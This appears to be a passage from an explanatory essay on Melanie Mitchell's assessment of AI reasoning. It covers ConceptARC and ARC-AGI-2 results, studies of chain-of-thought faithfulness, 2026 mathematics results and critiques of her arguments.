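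Much of the drop comes from requiring five successes in a row. A model that passed each check 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five on only 59% of puzzles. To separate this effect from a weak grasp of the rule, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every check. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different checks, and in 20.2% of trials with one check repeated five times. Most of the failures in this test therefore look like ordinary unreliability. When the check that involves making up a new example is excluded, the two rates are nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

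The models did far worse on 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, passing all five checks on only 1% to 8% of them. This is a reason not to rely on scores from public puzzles, which the models had probably seen in training. But the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers had no human scores for the five checks. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the usual way. People might also score well below their usual level if they had to write a program and pass four other checks for every puzzle.

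*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of whether models apply a rule consistently. Beger and Yi are co-authors, but Mitchell is not. The team generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They tested eight open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained networks for anyone to run, and two much smaller models that they trained from scratch on the new puzzles. The best of the ten, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

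Some of this inconsistency may also come from mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that found every rule but got one grid in ten wrong, on average, would solve all ten of a puzzle's grids only 35% of the time. Unclear puzzles are probably not the main cause, because on 69% of them at least one of the models solved every grid.

The researchers also recorded the models' internal activity, which they could not have done with o3. They made each recording after a model had read a puzzle's examples, then compared the recordings across puzzles. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules and layouts were quite different. At the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where this was clearest, two puzzles with the same operation produced more similar activity than two with different operations 73% of the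 time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still about 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Grouping the puzzles by ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", gave a lower figure of 64.5%.

Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models form stable abstractions of operations. If so, these models have learned something more general than the patterns of particular puzzles, though it matches the designers' concepts less closely. So far the researchers have found only a correlation, and have not shown that the models use these groupings to solve anything. They suggest testing this by altering a model's internal activity to resemble its activity on, say, recolouring puzzles, and seeing whether it starts to recolour.

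## As scores rose on ARC-AGI-2 and beyond, did Mitchell change her view?

Mitchell conceded more about reasoning models in 2026 than she had in 2024, but she kept her main doubts. Over the same period, scores on a harder version of ARC rose from about 4% to over 70%, and AI systems began to solve open problems in mathematics.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids and still requires only core knowledge. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted puzzles that plain search could not solve, because it had solved nearly half of the original private set.

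The new puzzles have larger grids, more objects and often several rules at once. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and put each into the hole that matches its shape. Some puzzles have steps that depend on earlier ones, so the solver can't tell where, say, the fifth object goes without placing the first four. In others, the rule varies with context, so shapes might stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline.

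Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept a puzzle for the test sets only if at least two people solved it. They divided the puzzles so that average human success differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. Programming experience and mathematical background made no clear difference to how well people did. The final puzzles were still not easy for everyone. People succeeded in 66% of attempts if each test grid is counted separately, and 75% if results are grouped by puzzle.

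Mitchell had listed what she wanted from a new benchmark in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, and ARC-AGI-2 meets only part of the list:

- **A larger private set.** She thought 100 puzzles too few for strong conclusions. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private puzzles and 120 semi-private ones. A score of 50% on 100 puzzles has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and 20 more puzzles reduce that only to about 9.
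- **Limits on cost, or separate categories.** The competition's time limit and the leaderboard's cost figures largely meet this request.
- **Graded levels of generalisation.** She wanted to see whether a solver could handle variations on a puzzle, then variations on a concept, then the same concept in other domains. ARC-AGI-2 has no such levels.

The test lacks levels because reviewers removed puzzles so alike that one program could probably solve both. This makes practice less useful, but it also means the test cannot show whether a model that solves one puzzle would solve a close variant. Mitchell's group later built tests that check this.

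### From 4% to 72%

In December 2024, Chollet had written that o3 might score below 30% on the new test. Based on partial testing, ARC Prize estimated a score of about 4% for o3-preview with six samples. Chollet and colleagues reported 3.0% for the released o3 at medium effort, and they regard any score under 5% as mostly noise.

The best entry in the 2025 competition, by a team called NVARC, reached 24% on the private set. According to Chollet and colleagues, it relied heavily on artificially generated training puzzles and on retraining during the test, methods of the kind that had disappointed Mitchell in 2024. A much smaller program, the Tiny Recursive Model, scored 8%, higher than the released version of o3, with only 7 million adjustable parameters.

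Commercial models soon overtook the competition entries. ARC Prize verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. The company Poetiq got 54% from Google's Gemini 3 Pro by having it repeatedly check and revise its solutions. In 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported 72.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Solver | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
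|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | March 2025 | about 4% (estimate) | not comparable |
| Released o3, medium effort | May 2025 | 3.0% | not given |
| NVARC (private set) | November 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's program | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 2026 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
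| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 2026 | 72.1% | $2.74 |

Opus 4.8 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.5 for only slightly more money. At low effort, it beat Poetiq's result at about one-eighteenth of the cost. Its best score is in the range of the human testers' average. As on ARC-AGI-1, familiarity with the format may have helped.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Opus 4.8 set a record with just 1.5%. But in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, or 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

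Mitchell doesn't discuss the ARC-AGI-2 scores in her two longest statements from this period. Her post on a December 2025 lecture covers o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and her own ConceptARC study. *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, doesn't mention ARC. Her group did use ARC-AGI-2 in its experiment that replaced the digits with symbols.

### Better methods instead of harder tests

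In February 2025, Mitchell published a two-part post, *LLMs and World Models*, on what language models learn from text. A model might learn a world model, an internal representation of how things work that it can apply to new situations. Or it might learn a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb that each work in a narrow range of cases. Either could produce high scores, but a bag of heuristics should fail unexpectedly when a problem falls outside its rules. In March she wrote a column on reasoning models for the magazine Science, which she announced in her newsletter as "AI learns to reason (or does it?)".

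In a December 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Mitchell argued that researchers should test AI systems with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. She ends her post on the lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by calling for "more rigorous evaluation methods" rather than harder benchmarks.

One of her examples was Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse was using small changes in the questioner's expression to judge when to stop. Harder sums would not have exposed this, because Hans could have used the same cues. Pfungst needed a control experiment that removed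 those cues.

By that reasoning, testing a model on ARC-AGI-2 is like giving the horse Clever Hans a harder sum. A model that does badly lacks some ability, but a model that does well could still be using unintended rules. The symbol experiment is closer to Pfungst's tests of the horse, because it changes something that should not matter to a solver that has understood the puzzle.

Mitchell described a similar test from her work with Martha Lewis. Other researchers had found that GPT-3 could match or beat people at analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and explained the new order to the solver. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. None of the models tested was a reasoning model.

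### What she conceded in 2026

In March, Riley (2026) asked Mitchell in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* whether language models were the best route to humanlike intelligence. She replied that making sense of new situations takes something like a world model, and that she did not think language models had that capacity yet. She also said AI's rapid rise had surprised her and that she was not one of the "die-hard AI haters".

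Her June essay in The Yale Review gives AI more credit and also criticizes it more. She credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and major improvements in weather prediction and drug design. She accepts that it can assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains. But she argues that its abilities are "jagged", meaning a system can do very well on one problem and fail on a similar one that a person would find no harder. She also argues that benchmark scores rarely predict real-world performance, and that if these systems have world models at all, the models are not like ours.

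She gave Quanta Magazine a shorter version in July, saying that reasoning models do better than ordinary language models: "It works. It improves things." But she added that the chain of thought is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of the text is not useful, since it can be removed.

In August, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduced a podcast in which Mitchell again argued that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. By then she accepted that the models were useful and often accurate. She still doubted that they generalised or understood things as people do, and that benchmarks measured what their makers claimed.

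### Is the chain of thought the real reasoning?

Several experiments support what Mitchell said about chains of thought. In 2025 work described by Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati and his lab at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model the lab trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid reasoning and then gave the right answer. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought.

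So the extra text can help even if its meaning does not matter. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. He thinks the text makes the model more likely to find and combine useful patterns from its training, which he calls "approximate retrieval". In her NeurIPS post, Mitchell also gives approximate retrieval as one reason that benchmark scores can overstate a model's abilities.

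Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined how much each reasoning step contributes to a model's answer. In leading open models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and performance barely fell when the researchers removed half of them. That supports Mitchell's third point, but it also implies that many of the steps did affect the answer. A person's rough working may also contain many unnecessary lines and still be related to the result.

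There is less evidence about the most powerful models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Outsiders mostly test smaller open models instead, and every researcher Quanta spoke to accepted that the findings might not apply to the most powerful ones. Still, Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning does much to encourage faithful reasoning, since it rewards correct answers.

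The doubt about faithfulness also applies to the rules that models stated in Mitchell's own ConceptARC study. In her NeurIPS post, she took the close match between those rules and the models' answer grids as evidence that the rules were faithful, but called such rules only a first approximation to an explanation.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the model had reasoned as a human would, without proof-checking software. He also said OpenAI had released the chain of thought for anyone to read, but the released text was a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

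OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported that the model of that name had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. *Proofs and reasons*, from Mitchell's own Santa Fe Institute, describes a working group on what it means to understand a proof. The group's co-organiser Simon DeDeo said the question mattered more now that machines were proving theorems once thought to be "at the absolute outer edge of human possibility".

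These results answer some of Mitchell's concerns better than any ARC score could. A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. It also matters little whether its chain of thought was faithful, because others can check every step of the proof. Kambhampati's account of models as doing approximate retrieval could still be right, since a new proof can combine known techniques in a new way, as many human proofs do. But if approximate retrieval can solve famous open problems, it is much more powerful than the name suggests.

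Mitchell's worry applies more strongly where nobody can easily check the answer. She told Quanta Magazine that how much a model's process matters depends on what the model is used for. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, is useful even though nobody knows exactly how it gets its results. But she wants a model to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust it, including in areas where its work is harder to verify than in mathematics.

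The proofs also don't refute her claim about jaggedness, and neither would success on more hard problems, because a jagged system can solve a very hard problem and still fail an easy one. Testing the claim means checking whether current models still make the strange mistakes on easy problems that she describes.

### Old models and moving goalposts

Bubeck replied bluntly to critics about those mistakes. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, had reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck called the results "wrong" and blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He works for the company that makes them and presented no new experiment to support the claim, but he added that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

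Bubeck was not talking about Mitchell's essay, but his objection applies to much of its evidence. The Yale Review essay describes three failures in detail:

- In a different Apple study, models did worse on simple word problems with irrelevant details added. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked and mentions that five were smaller than average, which makes no difference to the total. The study first appeared in October 2024, before o3.
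- GPT-4, released in 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.
- A neural network described in a 2018 paper classified skin lesions partly by whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in pictures of malignant ones.

These three examples are good illustrations of how a benchmark can mislead, whatever the age of the models. But Mitchell also writes that such failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed", and the examples can't support that claim about the models of 2026. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Sutskever is well informed and has no obvious reason to belittle the technology, but his opinion isn't test evidence either.

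Her group's September 2026 study, which included five extra checks on each rule, is better evidence because it found inconsistency in much newer models, such as GPT-5.4. However, part of that inconsistency was ordinary unreliability.

Readers have also accused Mitchell of moving the goalposts each time AI meets an old demand. Her record mostly contradicts this. Three days after OpenAI announced o3's scores, she had already set out her conditions on training, examples and computation, and proposed her tests of abstraction. Her 2025 NeurIPS principles and her group's 2026 experiments address the same questions. Of her demands, newer models come closest to meeting the one for modest computation, since they now match o3-preview's scores for a tiny fraction of the cost.

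The charge is stronger against her June essay, where she stresses that people, unlike language models, have bodies, a sense of self and concern for the consequences of their actions. None of these traits was among her criteria in December 2024, and no ARC score could show that a model had them. She had told Riley only three months earlier that she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body.

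Another weakness is that Mitchell never said in her 2024 post how well a model would have to do on the tests she proposed. She asked whether o3 could handle variants of a puzzle, for example, but didn't say what success rate would count as a yes. Without a threshold, neither she nor her critics can point to a result that would settle whether a model had met her standard.
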